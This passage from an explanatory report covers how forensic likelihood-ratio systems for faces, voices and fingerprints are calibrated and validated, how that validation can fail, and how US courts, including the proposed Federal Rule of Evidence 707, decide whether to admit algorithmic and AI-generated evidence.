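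An image generator could cause such a difference by making the people in some groups look too alike. The gap was roughly half as large with a second generator, so its size is uncertain, but real photos showed a gap in the same direction. In a collection of photos of 800 people, the shared calibration made LRs about 2.4 times too high for Indian faces and 3.5 times too low for white faces. The effect was much smaller in a second collection with clearer images.

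Calibrating each group separately did not improve the overall Cllr, and it would require the laboratory to assign the suspect to a group. Geradts tried adjusting each score by how strongly the disputed image resembles a set of other faces, which needs no group labels. A version based on the 100 most similar faces halved the gap on artificial video, but on real surveillance images it gave 4 to 7% of different-person pairs an LR above 1. A simpler version using all the faces gave only 0.5% of these pairs an LR above 1.

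With that simpler adjustment, a calibration based entirely on artificial CCTV stills had a Cllr of 0.020 on real surveillance images of 130 people, compared with 0.018 for a calibration based on the real images. This suggests that artificial faces could help laboratories that have few real images. But Geradts chose the combination after comparing several, and the 130 people were mostly Croatian, so the test doesn't establish whether the combination works equally well for other groups.

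### What these systems could support in a case

The Cllr values below come from different tests and don't rank the systems. They show roughly how strong the evidence might be when a case resembles the test:

| System | Cllr | Question it might help with | Question it can't answer on these results |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone records | 0.504 on average | Was the person running or riding a tram? | Was the person on a train or a tram? |
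| Japanese blog posts | 0.325 | Did one person write both posts? | Did the author of these emails write this threat? |
| Voice embeddings | 0.163 | Is this the same man in two similar recordings? | Is this the same man in a few seconds of noisy speech? |
| Commercial face system, CCTV stills | 0.127 | Does the image show the suspect or an unrelated person? | Does it show the suspect or a close relative? |

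Modest evidence can still be useful. An ideal system with a Cllr of about 0.5 typically gives an LR of about 8 when H1 is true. That would turn prior odds of 1 to 4 into posterior odds of 2 to 1. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the same LR would leave H1 very improbable.

The face system's high LRs depend on who else could be in the image. Geradts tested the systems on passport photos of artificial people who looked alike. Between 74 and 84% of these different-person pairs had an LR above 1, and 7 to 9% had an LR above 100. A system calibrated for look-alikes would give an LR above 100 to at most 1% of them. Artificial twins, generated from the same description, had an LR above 1 in 73 to 82% of comparisons. Geradts points out that they are not a substitute for real siblings. If a suspect says that the man on the CCTV is his brother, an expert would therefore need images of real brothers to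 calculate an LR.

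## Validating a system for casework, and how validation fails

Researchers test the systems they publish on their own data. A court needs to know how a system performs on material like that in the case, so a laboratory has to test it under similar conditions and decide whether it is good enough to use. Forensic scientists call this validation. Morrison quotes the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which held that without estimates of accuracy, an examiner's statement that two samples are similar is "scientifically meaningless".

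The most detailed advice is on voice comparison. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, ask how an expert can decide from test results whether a system is good enough for a particular case. Thirteen people wrote the consensus and seven more endorsed it. Meuwly, Ramos and Haraksim wrote a guideline for LR methods in general, and Ramos, Haraksim and Meuwly (2016), in *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation*, apply it to a fingerprint system. The guideline and the voice consensus largely agree, as expected given that Meuwly also co-wrote the consensus and Ramos endorsed it. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), the interpretation standard ISO 21043-4, applies to every forensic discipline but has much less detail on testing.

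### From intended use to a reported result

The laboratory starts by writing down what the system is for. Suppose a man made a threatening call from a mobile phone beside a busy road, and the police have 20 seconds of it. They also have an interview with a suspect, recorded in a quiet room. The intended use is to compare short, noisy calls with clear interviews, for men from a stated population. The laboratory also writes down the hypotheses. In the fingerprint example, H2 is that the mark came from someone unrelated to the suspect, so the results don't apply if the defence says the mark came from the suspect's brother.

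Next, the laboratory gathers test pairs of recordings, each known to come from the same speaker or from different speakers. Morrison and colleagues recommend that one recording in each pair resemble the disputed call and the other resemble the interview. Comparing two clear recordings, or two noisy ones, is a different task. The conditions to reproduce include the length of speech, background noise, distance from the microphone and compression by the phone network. The speaker's state matters too, since people sound different when they shout, are ill or disguise their voices. So does the time between recordings, because voices vary more over several years. No speaker in the test may appear in the training or calibration data, because that overlap would cause leakage.

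Morrison and colleagues leave it to the expert to judge whether the test data are close enough to the case. The expert should tell the court that this is a judgement and explain its basis. Support can come from research on how the system responds to changes in the data, and from measurements of the mismatch, such as the difference in noise level or seconds of speech. Morrison argues that the judgement is fairly safe from bias if the expert makes it before analysing the case material, when nobody knows which side it will help. This protection is weaker in voice comparison, because someone has to listen to both recordings to describe their conditions, but a colleague who takes no further part in the case could do that.

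A laboratory can validate a system in advance for conditions it expects to meet often, or collect new data for one case. If the case falls between two sets of conditions the laboratory has already tested, the consensus allows the expert to estimate performance from both, with an explanation. If no existing validation fits and the expert can't obtain suitable data, they should not compare the recordings.

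Before the test, the laboratory freezes the system by fixing the version of everything that affects the LR, including the classifier, its settings, the calibration mapping and any bounds. The laboratory can later prove that nothing changed if it records a checksum for each file, which is a number calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if the contents do.

The laboratory also sets its pass mark in advance. Ramos and colleagues say that these criteria should be transparent and hard to change once validation is under way. This matters because a useless system can score well by chance. Its Cllr would be exactly 1 in an endless test, but in any one short test it has roughly an even chance of scoring below 1. A developer who runs five independent tests and counts any score below 1 as a pass has about a 97% chance of at least one pass to report.

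The system then receives the pairs without the answers and produces an LR for each. The validation report should contain Cllr, a Tippett plot and enough detail about the data for a second expert to judge whether they were suitable. Readers should check how the report uses its terms. For example, the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Assessing LR system performance* uses "calibration" only for the process of adjusting LRs and calls the resulting quality "consistency".

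If the results show poor calibration, Morrison and colleagues advise the expert not to proceed with the case. Recalibrating the system may fix it, but a laboratory that uses the test pairs to recalibrate needs new pairs for the next test.

A useful validation report ends with limits that another person can apply. For the threatening call, the limits might be at least 15 seconds of speech, noise within a stated range, adult men with north-eastern accents, and one version of the software. A call with 8 seconds of speech would then fall outside the validation, whatever its score.

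After calculating the LR for the case, the expert also compares it with the range of LRs in the Tippett plot. Suppose that range is 1/1,000 to 100 and the LR for the case is 10,000. Morrison and colleagues call such a result suspicious, because a value so far outside the range probably results from a mistake, such as using test data from the wrong population. They accept an LR inside the range, or just beyond it, as supported by the validation.

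### What counts as a pass

The two groups disagree most about the threshold a system must meet to pass validation. Morrison and colleagues argue that the only logically justified threshold for Cllr is 1, provided that the system is well calibrated. Even weak evidence can matter when combined with other evidence. Four independent findings with an LR of 3 each, for the same pair of hypotheses, give a combined LR of 81. Dismissing each finding because its LR is close to 1 would discard that combined evidence, a mistake known as the defence attorney's fallacy.

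Ramos and colleagues leave the pass mark to each laboratory's policy and mention a Cllr below 0.2 as a possible criterion. They also test more than Cllr. Their "validation matrix" lists six properties, each with a measure, a criterion, a result and a decision. The system they tested converts scores from a police fingerprint search program into LRs. They developed it on simulated marks and validated it on marks from real cases. Their criteria mostly refer to a simpler baseline method that uses kernel densities. These are the main results for marks with eight minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, except for coherence, which covers marks with 5 to 12:

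| Property | Criterion | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cllr about as good as the baseline's 0.16, or better | 0.14 on simulated marks, 0.165 on real ones | Pass |
| Discrimination | Minimum Cllr about as good as the baseline's 0.145, or better | 0.14 on simulated marks, 0.11 on real ones | Pass |
| Calibration | Loss on real marks no more than 0.1 above the loss on simulated ones | 0.01 on simulated marks, 0.06 on real ones | Pass |
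| Robustness to scarce data | Less extreme LRs than the baseline's | Support for the wrong hypothesis of up to 10⁹, against more than 10⁹⁰ | Pass |
| Coherence | Better performance with every added minutia | Worse in places above nine minutiae | Pass, with a remark |
| Generalisation | Cllr on real marks no more than 0.1 above Cllr on simulated ones | 0.146 on simulated marks, 0.165 on real ones | Pass |

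The matrix's main strength is that it makes every decision visible, so readers can disagree with some of them. An LR that is wrong by a factor of 10⁹ passed because the baseline was even worse. A calibrated system gives such misleading support at most once in a billion comparisons, and this test had only about 8.3 million. The calibration criterion was also generous, since it would have allowed a loss of 0.11, eleven times the loss on simulated marks.

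A fixed pass mark of 0.2 has a different weakness, because it would reject calibrated systems that could help a court. But a Cllr just below 1 may be due to chance. With 50 independent test cases under each hypothesis, a Cllr of 0.95 typically varies by about 0.04 in either direction, so the system could easily be useless. A laboratory also can't take a pass mark from the literature, since, as van Lierop and colleagues point out, differences between data sets make published systems hard to compare.

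The threshold of 1 tests whether the evidence is informative at even prior odds. A laboratory choosing between methods should demand more, because a real case is often harder than the test. Either way, it also needs a separate limit on how misleading a single LR may be.

### Who does the testing, and what the standard requires

Under the consensus, the same expert may choose the data for a case, calibrate the system, run the validation and decide whether the result is good enough. The main safeguard is that a second expert can review the description of the data. The fingerprint example comes from the method's developers. PCAST urged more independence for software that interprets DNA mixtures, with evaluation by groups other than the developers.

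Independent testing can catch problems that a developer overlooks. But even if an outside group shows that a voice system works on telephone calls in general, the laboratory still has to show that its own staff, settings and calibration data give good LRs for the calls it receives. Outsiders can sensibly hold the test recordings and the correct answers, while the laboratory runs the system as it would in a case.

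Clause 4 of ISO 21043-4 requires laboratories to have documented methods that suit their intended use, but it only recommends that relevant validation studies support those methods. The clause says "should", which marks a recommendation in ISO standards, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. It doesn't set a pass mark or specify who should do the testing. It does require laboratories to justify and record any departure from a documented method, which matters when software changes.

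Part 3 of ISO 21043 covers analytical methods, such as the measurement of glass, and NIST lists validation among its subjects. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) explains how a laboratory can follow the standard while also calibrating and validating under casework conditions.

Work on a dedicated standard has been slow. In 2016, the University of Twente's *Global Standard for Determination of Evidential Value* announced a four-year project with the Netherlands Forensic Institute to write an ISO standard for validating LR methods, starting with biometrics. The British standards body, BSI, still lists a standard on that subject, ISO/IEC 22842-1, as a proposal on its committee page *IST/44/-/5*.

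### Test material that is better than the case's

Researchers need to know the true answer for every test pair, and good material is the easiest to label. In the fingerprint study, the real marks were 58 marks with 12 minutiae that examiners had already identified. The researchers call this "ground truth by proxy", because the labels come from human decisions. They then selected smaller groups of minutiae from each mark to represent poorer evidence:

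| Minutiae | Same-source comparisons | Equal error rate | Minimum Cllr | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 481 | 15.9% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 432 | 6.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 426 | 3.9% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 387 | 2.4% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 342 | 1.5% | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 286 | 2.2% | 0.063 | 0.074 |
| 11 | 190 | 2.7% | 0.081 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 58 | 1.8% | 0.057 | 0.084 |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false-match rate equals the missed-match rate. For eight minutiae, the study gives a Cllr of 0.13 here but 0.165 elsewhere, and doesn't explain the difference.

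Cllr is six times higher with 5 minutiae than with 12. Most of the increase comes from poorer discrimination, which recalibration can't fix. An expert who cited the 12-minutiae result in a case with 5 would greatly overstate the system's performance.

Even the row for 5 minutiae may be too favourable. Those minutiae come from marks that were clear enough to show 12 and that examiners were confident enough to identify. A smudged mark that shows only 5 may have less reliable detail. Ramos and colleagues suggest that LRs would be especially useful when examiners are unsure, but the test contains no marks that examiners failed to identify.

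This failure can be detected by comparing the case with the test data on measurements that don't depend on whether the samples come from the same source, such as the number of minutiae, the noise level or the width of a face in pixels. If a recording has less speech than 99% of those in the test, the test's Cllr doesn't describe how well the system performs on it. It also helps to check whether the test excluded recordings that were too noisy to process, since the system is most likely to fail on those.

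### How poorer recordings turn true matches into misleading evidence

Poor material weakens the evidence, and it can also make the LR support the wrong proposition if the laboratory keeps using a mapping fitted to good material.

Take a voice system whose scores for clear recordings average 6 for the same speaker and 3 for different speakers, with a standard deviation of 1 and normal curves. The formula for logistic regression with equal normal curves gives

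ln LR = 3 × (s − 4.5)

A typical same-speaker pair scores 6 and gets an LR of 90. Now suppose that traffic noise lowers every score by 2. The system separates speakers exactly as well as before, so the correct mapping has the same slope and a midpoint of 2.5 instead of 4.5. If the laboratory doesn't change the mapping, these are the results:

| Pair | Typical score | LR from the old mapping | Correct LR |
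|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker, clear | 6 | 90 | 90 |
| Same speaker, noisy | 4 | 0.22 | 90 |
| Different speakers, clear | 3 | 1/90 | 1/90 |
| Different speakers, noisy | 1 | 1/36,000 | 1/90 |

Every LR for a noisy recording is about 400 times too low. The share of same-speaker pairs with an LR below 1 rises from 7% to 69%, so most true matches now count as evidence that the speakers are different. Cllr rises from 0.24 to 1.64, well above the value for a system that gives no information. Minimum Cllr and the area under the ROC curve stay the same, because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

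Real noise rarely lowers all scores equally. It may lower same-speaker scores by 2 and different-speaker scores, which were low already, by only 1. The correct slope is then 2 and the midpoint 3. At a score of 4, the correct LR is 7.4, and the old mapping gives an LR 33 times too low. At a score of 2, its LR is about 240 times too low. Because the error varies with the score, multiplying every LR by one correction factor would not repair the mapping, and the laboratory has to fit a new one on noisy pairs.

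The error can also hurt an innocent suspect. If two recordings share a distinctive hum or the same phone compression, the software may score the voices as more similar than they are. If this raised every score by 2, the old mapping would give 69% of different-speaker pairs an LR above 1.

A small test under the right conditions would reveal the problem. For 30 noisy same-speaker pairs, a calibrated system should produce about 2 LRs below 1, but this one would produce about 21. On a Tippett plot, both curves would lie far to the left. Comparing the case's LR with the range in the validation would not reveal the problem, because 0.22 is an ordinary value in any test. That comparison can catch an LR that is too large, but it can't detect a wrong LR of plausible size.

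The fingerprint study shows a milder version of the same shift. Discrimination was better on real marks than on simulated ones, with minimum Cllr falling from 0.14 to 0.11, but calibration loss rose from 0.01 to 0.06. Total Cllr changed so little that neither change would have been visible from it alone. *Performance of likelihood ratio methods* warns that under extreme degradation, LRs that support the wrong hypothesis can become large, so laboratories should not assume that LRs will only weaken gradually.

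### A detector of fabricated evidence outside the laboratory

A Canadian project is developing a tool to help courts detect images and other evidence made or altered with AI. The tool combines several detection algorithms that vote on whether an item is AI-generated. In The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026), co-director Maura Grossman, a University of Waterloo computer scientist who also teaches law, said it was proving hard to make the tool as effective in the real world as it seemed in the laboratory. She has tried it twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful.

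Part of the explanation is that files change before they reach court. A social media site compresses an image and probably strips its metadata, which is stored information such as when and how the image was made. Each further transfer can change the data again, and by the time of a lawsuit three years later, the original is probably gone. If a detector relies on faint traces in the original file, few of them may remain.

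Two attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, and Grossman gave no details of the items or figures for the laboratory results. This kind of failure is fairly safe because the algorithms visibly disagreed. It could be more dangerous if they were unanimous but wrong. If they all learned from uncompressed files, compression might mislead them in the same direction, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

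The researchers would also have to convert the vote into an LR. For that, they would need known genuine and known fabricated images that have passed through the same websites and emails as the disputed one. Suppose the tool has seven algorithms, and they vote four to three for "fabricated" on 15% of these fabricated images and 12% of the genuine ones. The LR for that vote is 1.25, so it should barely change the court's view of whether the disputed image is fabricated.

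The project has about a year left. EconoTimes' *Grossman Says Court AI Tool Failed to Produce Useful Results* (2026) reports that it has $700,000 in funding over two years and that its intended users include people who represent themselves in court. These users are unlikely to know the conditions under which the tool was tested, so the developers would have to build its limits of use into the software. Grossman told The Canadian Press that the team no longer expects one tool to be the answer, and that a person would still have to testify about the reasons for a conclusion.

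### Populations missing from the data

If a group is missing from the data, features common to all its members look rare, and an innocent member can get an LR that is far too high. In Watt and colleagues' test, using the wrong regional population roughly tripled Cllr.

Small data sets can miss groups by chance, as could have happened with the 14 participants in the phone study. The simulated marks in the fingerprint study came from 26 people. If 3% of the population has a particular skin feature, there is a 45% chance that nobody in a random sample of 26 people has it.

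The validation data will often have the same gap, so the expert has to look for signs of it in the case material. The expert can compare the disputed recording with every speaker in the reference data. Suppose each of 100 reference speakers has an average score between 2 and 4 when compared with the others, but the disputed speaker averages 0.5. The disputed speaker then resembles hardly anyone in the data, and the expert should suspect a missing population. Noise in the disputed recording could also lower its scores, so the expert must rule that out by degrading the reference recordings to match it.

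A laboratory can also estimate beforehand how much a group missing from the calibration data would matter, by removing each known group in turn and testing the system on that group. If Cllr hardly changes for any group, a missing group may do little harm. If Cllr doubles for some groups, the laboratory should restrict the system to populations that it has tested.

### Different errors for different groups

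A group can be present in the data and still get worse LRs than everyone else, because the same mapping is applied to people whose scores are distributed differently. For example, a face system might use the same mapping as the voice system above. Scores for different-person pairs average 3 for most people, but 4 for a group that makes up 5% of the test. Scores for same-person pairs average 6 for everyone.

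| | Majority | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct LR at a score of 6 | 90 | 7.4 |
| LR from the shared mapping | 90 | 90 |
| Different-person pairs with an LR above 1 | 7% | 31% |
| Different-person pairs with an LR of 90 or more | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Where the correct LR for the smaller group is 7.4, the shared mapping gives twelve times that. A calibrated system can give an LR of 90 or more in at most 1.1% of different-person pairs. The rate in the smaller group is 2.3%, so the system is miscalibrated for that group. But the rate over the whole test is 0.24%, well within the limit, so a laboratory that checked only the overall rate would miss the fault.

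The numbers are invented, but Geradts found the same pattern in photos of real people, where a shared calibration made some groups' LRs wrong by a factor of more than two in either direction. An LR that is too low is also a problem because it can weaken a correct identification.

To find such differences, the laboratory has to report calibration separately for each group, with enough people in each. With 100 independent different-person pairs from the smaller group, it would expect about 2 LRs of 90 or more, where a calibrated system could have 1, and that difference could easily be due to chance. It would also expect 31 LRs above 1, compared with 7 in every 100 for the majority, and that difference would be easy to detect.

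ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) covers measuring how the performance of biometric systems varies across demographic groups. Finding the same error rate in every group would not show that an LR system is calibrated for each of them. Two groups can have the same error rate at one threshold even if a reported LR of 100 is correct for one group and should be 20 for the other.

### A model that changes after the test

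A software update can change the scale of the scores, so that the old calibration mapping no longer fits even if the new model is better. Suppose an update to the voice system raises the average same-speaker score from 6 to 8 and leaves everything else unchanged. Discrimination improves, but the correct LR for a score of 6 is now 12, while the old mapping still gives 90. The system would therefore report a weaker match than usual as strong evidence.

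The algorithm can also change within a single version of a program. The fingerprint program in the study uses one algorithm for marks with up to 9 minutiae and another for marks with 10 or more. The equal error rate rose from 1.5% at 9 minutiae to 2.2% at 10 and 2.7% at 11, although more detail should make the comparison easier. Ramos and colleagues attributed this to the switch, and passed the system because the program was part of the scope they had set. The switch doesn't explain why Cllr also rose from 0.074 at 10 minutiae to 0.10 at 11, since the program uses the same algorithm for both. Chance might explain that rise, because there were only 190 same-source comparisons from a few dozen marks.

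Those results also show the risk of estimating performance between two tested conditions. Linear interpolation between the Cllr values for 9 and 12 minutiae would give about 0.08 at 11.

A laboratory can check whether the model has changed by keeping a fixed set of recordings or images, running it through the system after every update and again on the day of the case, and comparing the results with the original scores. This is especially important when the supplier runs the software on its own servers and can replace it without telling anyone. If the scores differ by more than rounding error, the laboratory needs to recalibrate and validate the system again.

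Validating the software alone does not validate an LR that an expert has adjusted. Morrison cites a survey in which most of the respondents who used automatic voice comparison combined it with listening and their own judgement. If the system gives an LR of 90 and the expert lowers it to 30 after hearing an unusual vowel, the validation does not cover the 30. Morrison calls this use of technology "pernicious" because it gives a false impression of science. The expert's listening may well add information, but the laboratory would have to show this by testing the expert and the software together on recordings with known answers.

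### Use for a purpose that nobody tested

Much of the software that laboratories use for evidence was built for investigations. The fingerprint program searches a database of about 10 million cards to produce a list of candidates, so it saves time by rejecting poor matches early. A print that fails a quick first comparison scores −1, and one that fails a second comparison scores between 0 and 300. Only the rest go through the full comparison, and they score above 300.

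That design suits a search but causes problems for LRs. All the prints rejected in the first stage have the same score, however different they are from the mark. Kernel densities, which assume a smooth distribution, work badly on such scores, and the baseline method supported the wrong hypothesis by a factor of more than 10⁹⁰ in the worst cases. The researchers' own method models the three ranges separately. A plot of the scores is enough to reveal the problem, because it shows three separate clusters instead of the one continuous curve that a conversion method assumes.

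A validation may also not apply to a case because of how police found the suspect. The voice consensus explicitly excludes investigative uses. A validation on random pairs measures how often an arbitrary innocent person gets a high LR. In a calibrated system, an LR of 1,000 or more could occur in up to one in a thousand such comparisons. But if police search 200,000 prints with the same software, up to 200 prints from the wrong finger could reach that level, and the search puts those prints at the top of the list.

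The LR may still be correct for a suspect found by searching a database, provided that the prior odds reflect the search. A fact-finder who thinks that other evidence led police to the suspect will start from odds that are much too high. Misleading results will also be far more common among innocent suspects found this way than the Tippett plot suggests. To measure the system's performance in such cases, the laboratory would have to search the database for marks whose true source is missing from it, and test the LRs of the top candidates.

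## What courts require before admitting the result

Even a carefully validated LR reaches the fact-finder only if the law allows it. In US federal courts, the main test is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony. The side that calls the expert must persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder
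- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

Rule 702 has included the "more likely than not" standard since 2023. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been treating the rule's requirements as questions of weight, so they admitted doubtful testimony and left the jury to discount it. This works poorly for an LR, because a juror who learns that the reference speakers had the wrong accent can't tell whether to divide the LR by 2 or by 100.

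To judge reliability, courts use the factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They are whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer-reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Judges don't have to apply every factor in every case. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. The LR of 10⁷⁶ that logistic regression produced from 320 glass sources would be easy to challenge on this ground. An expert who set bounds on the LR before seeing the case can explain to the judge how the data limit it.

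| Requirement | What the expert can show | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 702(a), help | H1 and H2 match what the parties dispute | The LR concerns the source, but the dispute is about the activity |
| 702(b), sufficient data | How many people or objects the data come from, and how closely they match the case | Thousands of records from a few people |
| 702(c), reliable method | Cllr and calibration plots from new cases | Tests on convenient material only |
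| 702(d), reliable application | Validation under casework conditions with the same software version | The expert adjusted the LR by judgement |
| *Daubert*, peer review | Published descriptions and tests | The publication covers an older version |
| *Daubert*, standards | A written procedure, with pass marks set in advance | The procedure leaves the choice of population open |
| *Daubert*, general acceptance | Use by other laboratories | Scientists accept LRs but not this classifier |

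General acceptance matters most in states such as New York and Washington, which still use it as the main test, following *Frye v. United States* (1923). An expert can cite many statistical and forensic bodies that favour LRs, but a court may instead ask whether scientists accept the particular system, and a new classifier will have few users. The answer may also depend on whether the judge consults speech engineers or traditional voice examiners.

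### An error rate without a threshold

The *Daubert* factor of a known error rate suits an examiner who declares matches, because each declaration is either right or wrong. An LR system makes no declaration, so it has no error rate until someone picks a threshold. Take the voice system from the previous section, with average scores of 6 for the same speaker and 3 for different speakers:

| Threshold | Different-speaker pairs with a higher LR | Same-speaker pairs without a higher LR |
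|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.007% | 79% |

A defence lawyer could put the system's false-positive rate at 6.7% and a prosecutor could put it at 0.007%, and both would be right. The probability that the result in this case is misleading also depends on the prior odds, so neither figure gives that probability.

The error rate at a threshold of 1 also can't show whether a system overstates the evidence, because squaring every LR would leave that rate at 6.7%.

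The committee note to the 2023 amendment advises judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate for forensic methods where possible, so an expert can't simply decline to give one. The expert can reasonably report how often H2 cases in the validation reached an LR at least as high as the one in court, along with the number of people tested and the calibration results. With the voice system, 0.13% of different-speaker pairs and 50% of same-speaker pairs receive an LR of at least 90.

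The expert should warn the court not to divide those two percentages. Dividing them gives about 370, four times the correct LR, because both percentages include pairs with much higher scores than the pair in the case. The expert should also warn that this system's Cllr of 0.24 is not an error rate of 24%, since a judge could easily mistake it for one.

### Rulings on algorithmic results

Most decisions on algorithmic LRs concern probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates LRs for DNA mixtures. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), police had found a gun with DNA from three people on it. The program STRmix gave an LR of 49 million in favour of the defendant being one of them, although he would have contributed only about 7% of the DNA. The trial judge excluded the result, but the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed, citing the many peer-reviewed articles on STRmix,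 its use by other laboratories and its validation by the Michigan State Police.

For the error rate, the court relied on a study that compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to them. STRmix wrongly supported inclusion about 1% of the time, mostly with low LRs. That is the error rate at an LR threshold of 1, and it is of little use for judging an LR of 49 million. A calibrated system gives an LR that high to at most one non-contributor in 49 million, and 300,000 comparisons are too few to test this. Even if none of them produced such an LR, they would rule out only rates above about 1 in 100,000. The rest of the support for the number has to come from genetics and the program's model of DNA mixtures.

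A court may exclude an LR if the validation did not cover the laboratory or the sample, even if the software performed well in its own tests. In *People v. Hillary* (2016), a New York trial judge excluded a STRmix result in a murder case because the state police laboratory, whose DNA data the analysis used, had not validated the program internally. In *United States v. Williams* (2019), a federal judge in California excluded a result from a program called Bullet Proof because the laboratory had validated it for mixtures of up to four people, and the government could not show that this mixture had no fifth contributor.

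New York's highest court has considered who validated the software. In a different *People v. Williams* (2020), it held that a trial judge should not have admitted results from the Forensic Statistical Tool without a *Frye* hearing. New York City's medical examiner had developed the tool and tested it in-house. A state panel had approved it, but the court did not accept that approval in place of wider scientific scrutiny, though it upheld the conviction on other grounds. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), the same court accepted the commercial program TrueAllele. The record in that case included several peer-reviewed validation studies, some of which the developer had co-written.

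None of these rulings depended on a measure of calibration. Courts have asked more about whether someone tested the software, and on what kind of sample, than about whether its LRs were the right size.

Judges have ruled less often on machine learning. In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defence in a murder trial offered a phone video that an expert had sharpened with a commercial AI program. The judge excluded it under *Frye* because the program's methods were opaque and the defence could not show that forensic video analysts accepted it or that anyone had published peer-reviewed tests of it for such use. The program did not produce an LR, but an untested classifier would face the same objections.

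Decisions that admit DNA software are therefore weak precedents for other LR systems. McCarthy and colleagues' phone classifier has no equivalent of genetic theory behind it, and its data came from only 14 people. Its Cllr values and tests on new participants are relevant under Rule 702(c), but a judge could reasonably find data from 14 people insufficient under Rule 702(b), especially if the defendant moves in an unusual way.

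### AI output without an expert

Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on a classifier, but it doesn't clearly apply if a police officer runs the software and reads the output to the jury. A party could also offer the output with only a certificate of authenticity under Rule 902(13), which doesn't establish that the output is reliable. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Bellin would close this gap through hearsay law.

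In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, recommended releasing a draft of a new Rule 707 for public comment (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025). The draft was published in August. It would require "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a human witness. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

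The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The main argument for proposed FRE 707 is that a party should not be able to avoid a reliability test by not calling an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, AI outputs often function like expert testimony. At the committee's meeting in May 2026, the federal defender Nicole Owens said that defenders already see such evidence. Owens distinguished between copying a phone's contents, which may need no expert, and feeding them into an AI tool that infers patterns or relationships. Under that distinction, a list of steps and floors climbed would be a record, but a classifier's label of "driving" would be an opinion.

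The Department of Justice would prefer not to have Rule 707. Its representative said the problem is still only anticipated and argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. One witness had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer conclusions from generative AI without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). That search is limited evidence for waiting, because it covered generative AI, and a classifier that labels phone records is usually not generative. The search would also have missed evidence that nobody challenged and rulings that nobody published.

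The American Bar Association also opposed the proposed rule, calling it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Many critics worried that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would look like permission to omit the expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied in a letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that "the status quo already allows this".

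Roth's argument is the stronger one, since the draft rule would add a test where there may now be none. But the rule would rarely affect a laboratory that reports LRs, because it normally sends an expert, who must satisfy Rule 702 anyway. The rule would matter more for an officer who prints "driving, 95%" from a commercial program.

Some commenters wanted standards for AI separate from Rule 702. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, objected that the same output would then have to meet two different standards if an expert presented it.

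### The revised draft of Rule 707

Capra prepared three versions after the comments. The first always required an expert to establish reliability before admission, and the third also required an expert at trial. Committee members preferred the second, which ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert who explains how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note's examples of other proof are convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low error rate.

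The revised draft also requires reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond. It uses the term "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" to avoid covering emails and faxes. It also replaces the exemption for simple instruments with an exception for facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. The definition of AI comes from a 2020 statute and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This could include a simple logistic regression as well as a neural network. The Department of Justice remained concerned that many familiar tools combine AI with other technology.

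Under the note, judges would consider two points that correspond closely to what an LR system needs: whether the training data represent the population in the case well enough to give an accurate output, and whether the proponent has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances. The second point would exclude a voice system tested only on clear recordings if the disputed call is noisy.

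The first point mentions only training data, which is too narrow for LRs. A face system may learn from millions of varied images and still give LRs that are too high for one group if the calibration data come mainly from another. The note doesn't mention calibration, and its repeated reference to a low error rate raises the problem of the missing threshold again.

The exceptional route would also be hard to use for an LR. A published study can show that a voice system works on 20-second calls with traffic noise, but not that the call in this case resembles those calls or that the laboratory used the right calibration. To satisfy the fourth requirement, someone, usually an expert, has to examine the case material.

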